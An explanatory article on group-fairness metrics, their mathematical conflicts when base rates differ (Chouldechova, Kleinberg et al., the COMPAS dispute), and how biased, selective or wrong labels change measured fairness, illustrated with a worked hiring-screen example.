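# Group-fairness metrics under dataset bias

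## What group-fairness metrics measure and how a dataset can be biased

Group-fairness metrics compare how a decision system treats different groups of people, usually groups defined by a trait that anti-discrimination law protects, such as race or sex. The system may be a bank's credit model, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, or software that screens job applications. Some metrics compare how often the system accepts people from each group, and others compare how often it makes mistakes about them. Auditors use these metrics to look for discrimination, and developers use them as constraints when they build a model.

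Most of these metrics depend on knowing who really was creditworthy or qualified. The dataset's labels are meant to record this, but they may be wrong, or missing for some people. A metric calculated from such data reflects the data's faults as well as the model's behaviour.

### Four cells and the rates they yield

Suppose an employer uses an automated screen to decide which applicants get an interview. Two groups of 1,000 people apply, and 500 people in Group 1 and 300 in Group 2 are qualified for the job. A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome, which here means being qualified, so the base rates are 50% and 30%. In both groups, the screen accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

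Each applicant is either qualified or not, and the screen either accepts or rejects them. A confusion matrix is a table of the number of applicants in each of these four combinations. A true positive (TP) is a qualified applicant the screen accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a qualified applicant it rejects. A false positive (FP) is an unqualified applicant it accepts, and a true negative (TN) is an unqualified applicant it rejects.

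| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, qualified | 400 (TP) | 100 (FN) | 500 |
| Group 1, unqualified | 100 (FP) | 400 (TN) | 500 |
| Group 2, qualified | 240 (TP) | 60 (FN) | 300 |
| Group 2, unqualified | 140 (FP) | 560 (TN) | 700 |

All the basic rates are fractions of these counts.

| Rate | Formula | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 38% |
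| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 63.2% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 80% | 90.3% |

TPR and PPV are easy to confuse because they share a numerator, which in Group 2 is the 240 qualified people the screen accepted. TPR divides that number by all 300 qualified people, and PPV divides it by all 380 people the screen accepted. The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 minus TPR, so it is 20% in both groups.

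"Positive" refers to the outcome being predicted, whether or not it is desirable. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which studies reoffending, the positive outcome is a new offence and a positive classification means "high risk", so a false positive harms the defendant. In hiring, the applicant is harmed by a false negative instead.

### Three families of metrics

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, distinguishes a fairness criterion, which a model either meets or fails, from a fairness metric, which measures the gap between groups as a difference or a ratio. The common criteria fall into three families, depending on whether they use predictions alone, predictions given outcomes, or outcomes given predictions. In the formulas below, Ŷ is the decision (1 for accept), Y is the outcome (1 for positive), and A is the group.

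#### Predictions alone

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

The formula does not use outcomes, so an auditor can check the metric without knowing who is qualified. For the hiring screen, the difference is 50% minus 38%, or 12 percentage points. The ratio is 38 divided by 50, or 0.76.

The ratio comes from US employment law. Under guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), federal agencies generally treat an acceptance rate (which the guidelines call a "selection rate") below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring screen's ratio of 0.76 is below that threshold. A smaller gap can still count against an employer if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap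 may not count if a special recruiting programme has made a group's applicants atypical, or if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. For example, if only 20 people from Group 2 had applied, eight acceptances would give a ratio of exactly 0.80 and seven would give 0.70, so a single acceptance would determine whether the screen met the threshold.

The legal standing of these guidelines is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that they are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. In July OPM, the US government's personnel office, removed references to them from its own regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported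 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

The 0.8 threshold is also used in machine learning, however. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice: choose a metric, compute it once on a test set, and compare it with a fixed threshold such as 0.8. Ferrara objects that this practice raises false alarms in small groups, where the metric varies widely by chance, and misses real disparities in large ones.

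In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to demographic parity itself for two reasons. First, an employer could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. Second, a perfectly accurate model violates it whenever base rates differ. In the example, a screen that accepted exactly the qualified applicants would have acceptance rates of 50% and 30%, giving a ratio of 0.60. The actual screen is wrong about one applicant in five, yet its ratio of 0.76 is closer to parity.

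Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. An evaluator who suspects that biased records produced the gap in base rates also has some reason to prefer statistical parity, because it ignores those records.

#### Predictions given outcomes

Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that compare people with the same outcome. Equalized odds requires

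P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1

which amounts to equal TPR and equal FPR across groups. Equal opportunity keeps only the half with y = 1, so it asks for equal TPR and says nothing about the unqualified. Applied to hiring, it means that a qualified applicant has the same chance of an interview whichever group they belong to. The screen satisfies both criteria, with gaps of zero in TPR and in FPR. A perfect model always satisfies them too, which Hardt and colleagues count as their main advantage over demographic parity.

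Many systems produce a score between 0 and 1 before anyone sets a cut-off. For these scores, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines a counterpart. It requires both groups to have the same average score among people with a positive outcome, and the same average score among people with a negative outcome.

#### Outcomes given predictions

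Predictive parity starts from the decision and asks how often it was right. It requires equal PPV:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 2)

The hiring screen fails this criterion because four in five of the people it accepts from Group 1 are qualified, compared with fewer than two in three from Group 2, a gap of 16.8 percentage points. Baumann describes a broader criterion, sufficiency, which also requires equal negative predictive values. The screen fails that too, because its negative predictive values for the two groups are 80% and 90.3%.

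Kleinberg and colleagues define calibration within groups for scores. It requires that, among the people in each group who receive the score s, a share s have the positive outcome. Chouldechova's definition is slightly weaker, since it requires only that people with the same score be equally likely to have the outcome in both groups. If half of the people with a score of 0.6 in each group reoffended, the score would meet Chouldechova's definition but not the stricter one.

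A score can satisfy calibration and fail predictive parity, although the two metrics look almost identical. Suppose the hiring screen accepts everyone with a score of 0.6 or above. All 500 people it accepts from Group 1 have a score of 0.8. Of the 380 it accepts from Group 2, 60 have a score of 0.8 and 320 have a score of 0.6. If the scores are calibrated, 400 of the accepted people in Group 1 are qualified, and 48 + 192 = 240 of those in Group 2, which match the counts in the confusion matrices above. A given score corresponds to the same probability of being qualified in both groups, but PPV differs because most of Group 2's accepted applicants score exactly at the cut-off.

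The choice of metric family can determine the result of an audit. Chouldechova recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that the tool's error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied predictive parity, and both claims were correct. The hiring screen has the opposite profile, with equal error rates and unequal PPV. Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. prove that some such conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

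### True outcomes and recorded labels

Every figure for the hiring screen except the scores comes from eight counts, four for each group. Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this kind "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, outcome and group. Two datasets with the same eight counts therefore give the same metrics, even if the employer labeled applicants as qualified based on careful work trials in one and a manager's prejudices in the other.

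Hardt and colleagues take Y to be the true outcome and assume that the evaluator has it. With real data, using two symbols is safer. The true outcome, Y*, is what the evaluator wants to know, for instance whether an applicant would do the job well. The recorded label, Y, is the value in the dataset that stands in for it, for instance a manager's rating after a year. In the hiring example, Y equals Y* for all 2,000 applicants, which is rarely true of real hiring data.

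Label bias is present when recorded labels differ from true outcomes at rates that depend on the group. Hinnefeld, Mammo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, give the example of a school dataset that uses suspensions to label which children misbehave. These labels are biased because schools are more likely to suspend or expel Black and Latino children than white children for similar behaviour. Errors that occur at the same rate in every group, such as a clerk mistyping one record in fifty, are not label bias, though they can also disturb some metrics.

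A label can also be recorded accurately but be a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. Baumann cites a widely used healthcare algorithm that was meant to find patients with high needs and used their healthcare costs as the label. The algorithm favoured white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed.

A dataset has selection bias when the people in it differ systematically from the population the model is meant for. The recruiting exception in the EEOC's guidelines describes an everyday case, in which an employer runs a special programme to attract applicants from one group and the people who respond are unlike that group's usual applicants. Hinnefeld and colleagues use the term "sample bias" for data in which the chance of inclusion varies with both group and outcome. Their example is a graduate school where women apply mostly to the departments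 that reject most applicants. Pooled data from such a school contain many rejected women and many accepted men, regardless of whether individual departments discriminate. Berkeley's pooled admissions data showed a bias against women that reversed when analysts looked at each department.

A dataset can also underrepresent a group, meaning that it contains too few members of the group, whether or not those present are typical of it. A company with records on 960 men and 40 women may have this problem even if the 40 are perfectly representative of the women in its trade. Any rate for women is then computed from at most 40 people, and the TPR from only the qualified women among them. Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the evaluator knows the joint distribution exactly. This is reasonable for defining the metrics, but anyone who applies them still has to deal with the small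 sample.

Selective labels arise when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. The central case in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) is bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether the defendant returns for trial or commits another crime. A detained defendant can do neither, so the data don't contain the outcome that a risk tool is supposed to predict.

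*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the relation as Y = Z·Y*, where Z is 1 if the outcome is observed and 0 otherwise. A recorded 0 can therefore mean either that the outcome was negative or that it was not observed, and an analyst who ignores Z will mix the two. If the employer in the hiring example learned only about the applicants its screen accepted, it would have labels for 880 of the 2,000 applicants. The other 1,120 include 160 qualified applicants whom no record would identify as qualified.

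De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, classify selective labels as a form of selection bias. They argue that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything relevant that the decision maker saw. The data may well omit something a judge saw, such as the defendant's manner in court, so released and detained defendants with identical files may differ in ways the data do not record.

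Several of these faults can occur in one dataset. In Baumann's hypothetical example, a model predicts reoffending with maximum accuracy on historical data, but judges had released far fewer people from some groups and police had been less likely to catch reoffenders from others. The judges' decisions would produce selective labels and the uneven policing would produce label bias, and predicting the recorded label more accurately would not correct either problem.

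### Biased training data and biased evaluation data

Bias in a dataset has different effects depending on whether developers use the data to train a model or to evaluate it. Bias in training data changes the model. If a school trains a model on suspensions, it will flag different children than a model trained on actual behaviour would, and the children it flags will bear the consequences.

In evaluation data, the same bias changes an auditor's measurements but not the model or its decisions. The hiring screen accepts 380 people from Group 2, of whom 240 are qualified. If a prejudiced manager records some of the qualified ones as failures, the acceptance rate is still 38%, but those employees move from the true-positive cell to the false-positive cell. Group 2's TPR and PPV therefore fall, and its FPR rises.

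Researchers distinguish a clean test set, which they take to reflect true outcomes in the intended population, from a biased test set, which carries the bias under study. A clean test set is easiest to obtain in an experiment, because researchers add the bias themselves and can keep an unaltered copy of the data. An employer's or a court's records, however, usually come from the process whose fairness is in question.

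Holding back part of the data for testing does not solve this. Hinnefeld and colleagues added artificial bias to a dataset before dividing it into training and test portions, so both portions carried the bias. The same happens when a developer randomly splits a dataset that is already biased. A model that has learned to predict suspensions can have low measured error rates on a test set of suspensions even where it is wrong about how the children behaved.

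## Why the metrics conflict even when the data are correct

The hiring screen has equal error rates but unequal PPVs, even though its records are complete and correct. Better data would not close this gap, because an imperfect screen mathematically cannot satisfy all the criteria at once when the two groups have different base rates.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict between fairness metrics to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. The dispute over COMPAS revived the question in 2016.

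### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, treated scores above 4 as high risk, and checked who had reoffended within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the tool predicted reoffending correctly at similar rates for Black defendants (63%) and white defendants (59%), but made very different mistakes for the two groups. The error rates and base rates in the first three rows below are from Chouldechova, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

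| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffending (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 62% | 59% |
| Share classified as high risk | 59% | 34% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk score. The PPVs of 62% and 59% still support Northpointe's reply about predictive parity. They also match the percentages that ProPublica had reported as similar, so the two sides agreed on much of the evidence.

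Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about whether to evaluate the tool from the judge's perspective or the defendant's. A judge who sees a high-risk score wants to know how likely this defendant is to reoffend, which is what PPV measures. ProPublica replied that the scores look very different to defendants, particularly those the tool wrongly classified as future criminals. Someone who is not going to reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high-risk score anyway, which is the FPR.

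Some critics objected that a cut-off of 4 was too low and proposed 7, but Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates at that cut-off too. The gaps could also affect sentencing. If high-risk defendants received a longer sentence and everyone else a shorter one, the average racial difference in sentence length among people who do not reoffend would be the gap in FPR multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. If a high-risk score added 12 months, then among defendants who do not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants.

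The base rates count only recorded offences, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in constructing ProPublica's two-year dataset had inflated its overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected PPV, but had little effect on FPR and FNR. PPV depends on the mix of reoffenders and others, whereas each error rate is calculated within a single outcome class, so including too many reoffenders need not change it. Correcting the base rates would remove the conflict between the criteria only if it made the two groups' rates equal.

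### An identity that links the rates

Chouldechova explained the dispute with an identity that holds for any confusion matrix. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It has pN actual positives, of whom the system classifies a share 1 − FNR as positive. It has (1 − p)N actual negatives, of whom the system classifies a share FPR as positive. So:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

FP = (1 − p)N × FPR

PPV is TP / (TP + FP), and 1 − PPV is FP / (TP + FP), so FP / TP equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. Substituting the two expressions above and solving for FPR gives:

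FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the first factor on the right differs between them, so their FPRs must differ too.

In the hiring example, Group 2 has a base rate of 30%, a PPV of 63.2% and an FNR of 20%, so the formula gives an FPR of 20%. If the employer wants to raise Group 2's PPV to Group 1's 80% while keeping TPR at 80%, the formula gives an FPR of 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or 8.6%. The screen would still accept 240 qualified applicants from Group 2 but could accept only 60 unqualified ones, down from 140. Unqualified applicants from Group 1 would then have a 20% chance of an interview, compared with 8.6% for those from Group 2.

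Other adjustments have the same problem. If Group 2's FPR stays at 20%, its PPV would reach only 68.2% even if the screen accepted all 300 of the group's qualified applicants. The employer could instead lower Group 1's PPV to 63.2% by accepting about 233 of that group's unqualified applicants instead of the current 100, but this would raise Group 1's FPR to 46.7% without benefiting anyone in Group 2.

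The COMPAS figures illustrate the trade-off between equal error rates and equal predictive values. If the tool had had the same error rates for Black defendants as for white defendants, 70% of the Black defendants it classified as high risk would have reoffended, compared with 59% of the white defendants. A judge would then have had reason to interpret the same classification differently depending on the defendant's race.

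Under the identity, groups with different base rates can have equal TPR, FPR and PPV only if PPV is 100%, which makes the middle factor zero and therefore FPR zero. For example, a very strict screen might accept 250 qualified applicants from Group 1, 150 from Group 2 and nobody else. It would miss half of the qualified applicants in each group, so TPR would be 50% in both, with FPR at zero and PPV at 100%. Its negative predictive values would still differ, at 66.7% and 82.4%, so it would satisfy predictive parity but not the broader criterion of sufficiency.

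### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. A score can meet three conditions together only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores among the positives of both groups, and equal average scores among the negatives of both groups.

The proof is short. Call the average score of positives y and the average score of negatives x. Calibration means that, of the people with score s, a share s are positive, so the scores of these people add up to the number of positives among them. Adding over all scores, a group's total score equals its number of positives, which is pN. The same total is also pN·y + (1 − p)N·x. Setting the two equal and dividing by N gives:

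p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

which rearranges to:

x = p(1 + x − y)

The two conditions on averages make x and y the same in both groups, so this equation must hold for both base rates, p₁ and p₂. Subtracting one version from the other gives (p₁ − p₂)(1 + x − y) = 0. If the base rates differ, y = 1 + x. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, x must be 0 and y must be 1. Every negative therefore scores 0 and every positive scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

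If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

The proof applies to any method of producing scores, whether a human expert's judgment or a model. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the scorer knows the true probability of a positive outcome for every combination of features. More training data would therefore not resolve the conflict unless it included new features that made the outcome certain.

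The theorem also has an approximate version. If a score nearly meets all three conditions, the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect. How near depends on a function that shrinks to zero with the size of the violations. The theorem does not specify this function, so it alone does not determine whether a tolerance of, say, five percentage points is strict or generous.

The theorem concerns average scores, and decisions made with a single cut-off can behave differently. Suppose the hiring scores are calibrated and all rejected applicants in a group have the same score. Calibration then requires that score to be 0.2 in Group 1 and about 0.1 in Group 2. Qualified applicants have an average score of 0.68 in Group 1 and 0.53 in Group 2, consistent with the theorem. Yet the cut-off at 0.6 still produces equal TPRs and equal FPRs. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic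 Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) cites work by Reich and Vijaykumar on this possibility, in which the score meets one criterion and the decisions based on it meet the other. The decisions still have unequal PPVs, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

### Where demographic parity clashes with the other families

A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their acceptance rates differ by:

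(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

For the hiring screen, this is 0.2 × 0.6, which gives the 12-point gap. When base rates differ, the gap can be zero only if TPR equals FPR. A screen can then satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if it selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about who is qualified.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity are easier to combine, because equal opportunity doesn't limit how many unqualified applicants are accepted. The employer could keep TPR at 80% in both groups and accept 500 people from each. Group 2's 500 would include 260 unqualified applicants, raising its FPR to 37.1%.

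Equal acceptance rates can also occur with equal PPV. Suppose the screen accepts 300 people from each group, 240 of them qualified. PPV is 80% in both groups, but TPR is 48% in Group 1 and 80% in Group 2. Among rejected applicants, 37.1% are qualified in Group 1 and 8.6% in Group 2. This violates sufficiency, which requires accepted people to be equally likely to be qualified in both groups, and rejected people too. When acceptance rates are equal, both conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal.

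Smola and Smola combine these cases in one theorem about scores. When base rates differ, no imperfect score that carries information about the outcome can fully satisfy any two of the three families. The possibilities for yes-or-no decisions are as follows.

| Criteria required together | What remains possible when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only decisions unrelated to the outcome |
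| Demographic parity and equal PPV | Useful decisions, but negative predictive values differ |
| Demographic parity and sufficiency | Nothing |
| Equalized odds and equal PPV | Only decisions with no false positives, or with no true positives |
| Equalized odds and sufficiency | Only decisions that separate the two outcomes perfectly |

### How much unfairness has to remain

The theorems above apply to criteria that hold exactly. In practice a developer usually wants to know how large the remaining gaps have to be. Elzayn and Goldin derive an equation for this. They assume that the score is globally calibrated, meaning calibrated for both groups taken together, though not necessarily for each one. For a yes-or-no outcome:

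δ_B + δ_C = MSE × [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)]

Here δ_B sums up the gaps in average score between groups among people with the same outcome. δ_C sums up the gaps in outcome between groups among people with the same score. Both give more weight to outcomes or scores where both groups have many members. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between score and outcome. The bracketed term measures how much more common Group 1 is among the positives than among the negatives.

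Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". If both gaps are zero, then either the error or the bracket must be zero, which recovers the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

In the hiring example, 72.7% of the 880 accepted applicants are qualified, compared with 14.3% of the 1,120 rejected applicants. Using these two percentages as scores gives an MSE of 0.156. Group 1 makes up 62.5% of the qualified and 41.7% of the unqualified, a difference of 0.208, so the budget is 0.156 × 0.208, or about 0.032. TPR and FPR are equal across groups, so δ_B is zero, and the gaps in PPV and negative predictive value account for the whole budget.

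The altered screen, which accepts only 60 unqualified applicants from Group 2, is more accurate, so the budget falls to 0.028. About 0.011 of that comes from the new gap in FPR and 0.017 from the gap in negative predictive value. If a developer equalized PPV without improving accuracy, the budget would not fall, and the developer could only move unfairness from one metric to another.

Elzayn and Goldin found this pattern when they applied standard fairness methods to COMPAS and other benchmark data. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another, and the total grew when accuracy fell. However, the total can be small even when individual gaps are large, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The equation also depends on global calibration, which developers often have to impose by adjusting the scores afterwards.

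The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. In Elzayn and Goldin's counterexample, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether the outcome is in the lower or upper half. It predicts 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome.

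The groups then have average outcomes of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model is far from perfect. Even so, people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction, so both kinds of gap are zero.

The counterexample depends on a sudden jump in predictions, which differ by 0.5 between a person whose outcome is 0.49 and one whose outcome is 0.51. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns under two conditions: a group's share of the population only rises, or only falls, as the outcome increases, and average predictions never differ by more than the outcomes do. Many ordinary models shrink predictions towards the average and may well satisfy the second condition, so the counterexample is a poor guide to what developers can expect from, say, a model of income.

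### Why a longer checklist does not settle the matter

The main result in Smola and Smola is that no finite checklist can certify that a model is fair, even if an auditor responds to these conflicts by checking more criteria.

A group-fairness criterion can be treated as a comparison of averages. It takes some function of people's features, such as 1 if the screening process accepts a person and 0 if it does not, and holds if the function's average is the same in both groups. The whole difference between the two groups' data can be represented as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, and each criterion measures that vector's component in one direction. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions, so the vector can be nonzero but perpendicular to all of them. Every criterion on the list then holds, but a new criterion that measures along the vector fails.

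For example, two groups might have the same average exam mark and the same pass rate, while one has many more marks above 90. Adding the share of marks above 90 to the checklist would reveal this difference, but another pair of groups could match on all three measures and differ somewhere else.

Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal. It needs only that the groups' features differ in distribution, which is true of almost any two groups. Because this condition is so easily met, a failed criterion may have nothing to do with whether the screen treats anyone unfairly. For example, some criterion fails if one group lives further from the office on average. Smola and Smola conclude that people should choose criteria deliberately for the setting.

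They also show that the worst possible leftover difference shrinks as the auditor checks more criteria, provided the auditor picks the most informative ones. On COMPAS data, the leftover difference was too small to measure after only two criteria. Those two were mathematically optimal criteria calculated from the data, though, so an auditor who checks acceptance rates and FPR has no guarantee of the same result.

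### When people respond to the system

All of these results take the base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let them change. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that an imperfect system will classify them. Complying costs a person c, and a favourable decision is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. A person who complies gets the favourable decision with probability TPR, and a person who does not gets it with probability FPR. So people comply if:

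c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The base rate is the share of the group whose costs fall below this threshold, and whoever sets the stakes can move it.

Penn and Patty show how a designer can satisfy error-rate balance and predictive parity together by equalizing base rates. The designer first equalizes TPR and FPR across groups, randomly adjusting decisions where necessary, and then sets the stakes separately for each group until both comply at the same rate. With equal base rates and equal error rates, PPV is equal too. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds, since equal base rates are one of its exceptions.

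The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different people. In one of their examples, compliance costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. If TPR exceeds FPR by 60 percentage points and the stakes are 1 for everybody, about 73% of the low-cost group and 34% of the high-cost group comply. The designer would have to raise the stakes for the high-cost group to about 2.7 to bring its compliance up to 73%. Members of that group could then be fined more than twice as much for the same finding.

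Unequal stakes are unavoidable when one group faces higher costs throughout, as in this example. When neither group does, the designer can always find stakes that work for both, although sometimes only by discouraging compliance. Penn and Patty restrict the argument to behaviour that people can still change, such as tax compliance or meeting the conditions for a benefit, so it does not apply to medical diagnosis or judgements about past conduct. It also requires the designer to know how each group would respond to larger rewards or penalties, which few employers or courts could claim to know.

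### Approximate fairness

Metrics can conflict without the conflicts being serious in practice. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes a "Fairness Disagreement Index" and reports high disagreement for face recognition models, but the result is doubtful. The groups are based on the initial letters of people's names, and accuracy, FPR and FNR all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The index seems high because higher values are better for accuracy but worse for error rates. The published group figures give an index of about 0.91 with raw accuracy, but about 0.02 when accuracy is converted to an error rate. The published accuracies are also too low to be consistent with the published FPRs and FNRs.

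Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *The Possibility of Fairness*, and they are optimistic. They argue that practitioners rarely need metrics to be exactly equal, and they examine what is possible when FPR, FNR and PPV can each differ between groups by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentage points.

They first counted the combinations of rates that satisfy the arithmetic, in steps of one percentage point and across all pairs of base rates. They found 3,640 with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations even for groups whose base rates differed by nearly 20 points, especially when both base rates were close to 50% or when PPV was higher.

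In the hiring example, the employer could bring all three gaps within 10 points, with Group 1 unchanged, by rejecting 42 more of Group 2's unqualified applicants. This would lower Group 2's FPR to 14% and raise its PPV to 71%. The employer could not meet a 5-point tolerance without also changing Group 1's results, because even an FPR of 15% and a TPR of 85% would give Group 2 a PPV of only 70.8%.

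Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese students, Taiwanese loans, diabetes risk in Bangladesh and US census-type surveys. For each combination of outcome and sensitive attribute, they looked for a set of people to select that would meet the fairness constraints without lowering PPV, which they capped at 70%. They varied the number of people selected, since an employer, for example, may have a limited number of interviews to offer. In 29 of 32 combinations, they found such a set for at least one selection size.

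The size of the base-rate gap alone did not determine where the failures occurred. No selection worked for the Ukrainian German-language examination, where base rates were 27.0% for rural students and 8.6% for urban students, a gap of 18.4 points. For travel time to work in New York, the largest gap between racial groups was slightly wider, at 20.6 points, but the base rates were closer to 50%, and selections of 5% to 55% of people worked.

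These results are limited because the search used the true outcomes to choose whom to select, which no model can do when it makes a real decision. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model that achieves these results is a separate problem. In the hiring example, there are 42 unqualified applicants to reject, but the screen accepted them because it could not tell them from qualified ones.

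Small selections also make the test easier to pass. In the diabetes data, 90.1% of women and 44.8% of men had the positive outcome, and a system could meet the constraints only by selecting 5% to 10% of people. If it selects 5% and 70% of its selections are correct, its overall TPR is under 6% and its FPR is about 4%. When rates are this low, a gap of a few points between groups can mean that one group's rate is several times the other's.

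Demographic parity adds a further constraint, and Smola and Smola give a bound that puts a price on it. For yes-or-no decisions, each group must satisfy:

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (acceptance-rate gap + larger error-rate gap) / base-rate gap

where the larger error-rate gap is whichever of the gaps in TPR and FPR is bigger. In the hiring example the base-rate gap is 0.2. If the employer allows gaps of 2 points in acceptance and error rates, TPR can exceed FPR by at most 20 points, so the screen would be of little use. At 5 points the limit is 50, still below the present screen's 60. At 10 points the limit is 100, which is no restriction at all. Whether the conflict is severe or negligible therefore depends heavily on a choice within the range that Bell and colleagues consider reasonable.

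None of this work establishes which tolerance counts as fair. Bell and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance in advance with stakeholders and subject experts. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue for keeping several conflicting metrics because dropping one also drops the moral view behind it. They call for research into acceptable "tolerance bands" but do not propose a number.

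A single tolerance for gaps between groups, in percentage points, is unlikely to work everywhere. Suppose a hiring screen has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in Group 1, and a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 5% in Group 2. The PPVs are 88.9% and 87.9%, so no gap exceeds 5 points. But an unqualified applicant from Group 1 is twice as likely to get an interview as one from Group 2, and ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS was a ratio of almost two in false positives. An extra interview for an unqualified applicant may take up an hour of an employer's time, whereas a wrong high-risk score can help keep someone in jail, so there is a good case for setting the tolerance by the harm each error causes.

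## How wrong labels change each metric

Wrong labels change some metrics but not others, so a measured gap between groups can appear, grow or disappear. This problem is separate from the conflicts between metrics, which arise even when every label is correct.

Suppose the assessors who decide which applicants count as qualified wrongly record 100 of Group 2's 300 qualified applicants as unqualified. Group 1's records remain correct. The hiring screen and its decisions stay the same, so any change in the metrics comes from the wrong records.

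### Errors at random among the qualified

The screen accepts 80% of Group 2's qualified applicants. If the assessors' errors fall on qualified applicants at random, about 80 of the 100 will be people the screen accepted and 20 will be people it rejected. An auditor who trusts the records then gets these figures for Group 2:

| Group 2 | True outcomes | Recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 20% |
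| Acceptance rate | 38% | 38% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 27.5% |
| PPV | 63.2% | 42.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 90.3% | 93.5% |

TPR stays the same because the errors mislabel a third of the accepted qualified applicants and a third of the rejected ones as unqualified. PPV falls because 80 true positives become false positives. FPR rises because the screen accepts the 100 mislabeled applicants far more often than it accepts applicants who are truly unqualified.

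In general, if a share v of a group's actual positives have a negative label, and the errors are random among those positives, then acceptance rate and TPR stay the same and the other rates become:

measured PPV = PPV × (1 − v)

measured FPR = [(1 − p) × FPR + p × v × TPR] / [(1 − p) + p × v]

measured negative predictive value = 1 − (1 − v) × (1 − negative predictive value)

The measured FPR is a weighted average of the true FPR and the TPR, so it exceeds the true FPR for any screen that accepts positives more often than negatives.

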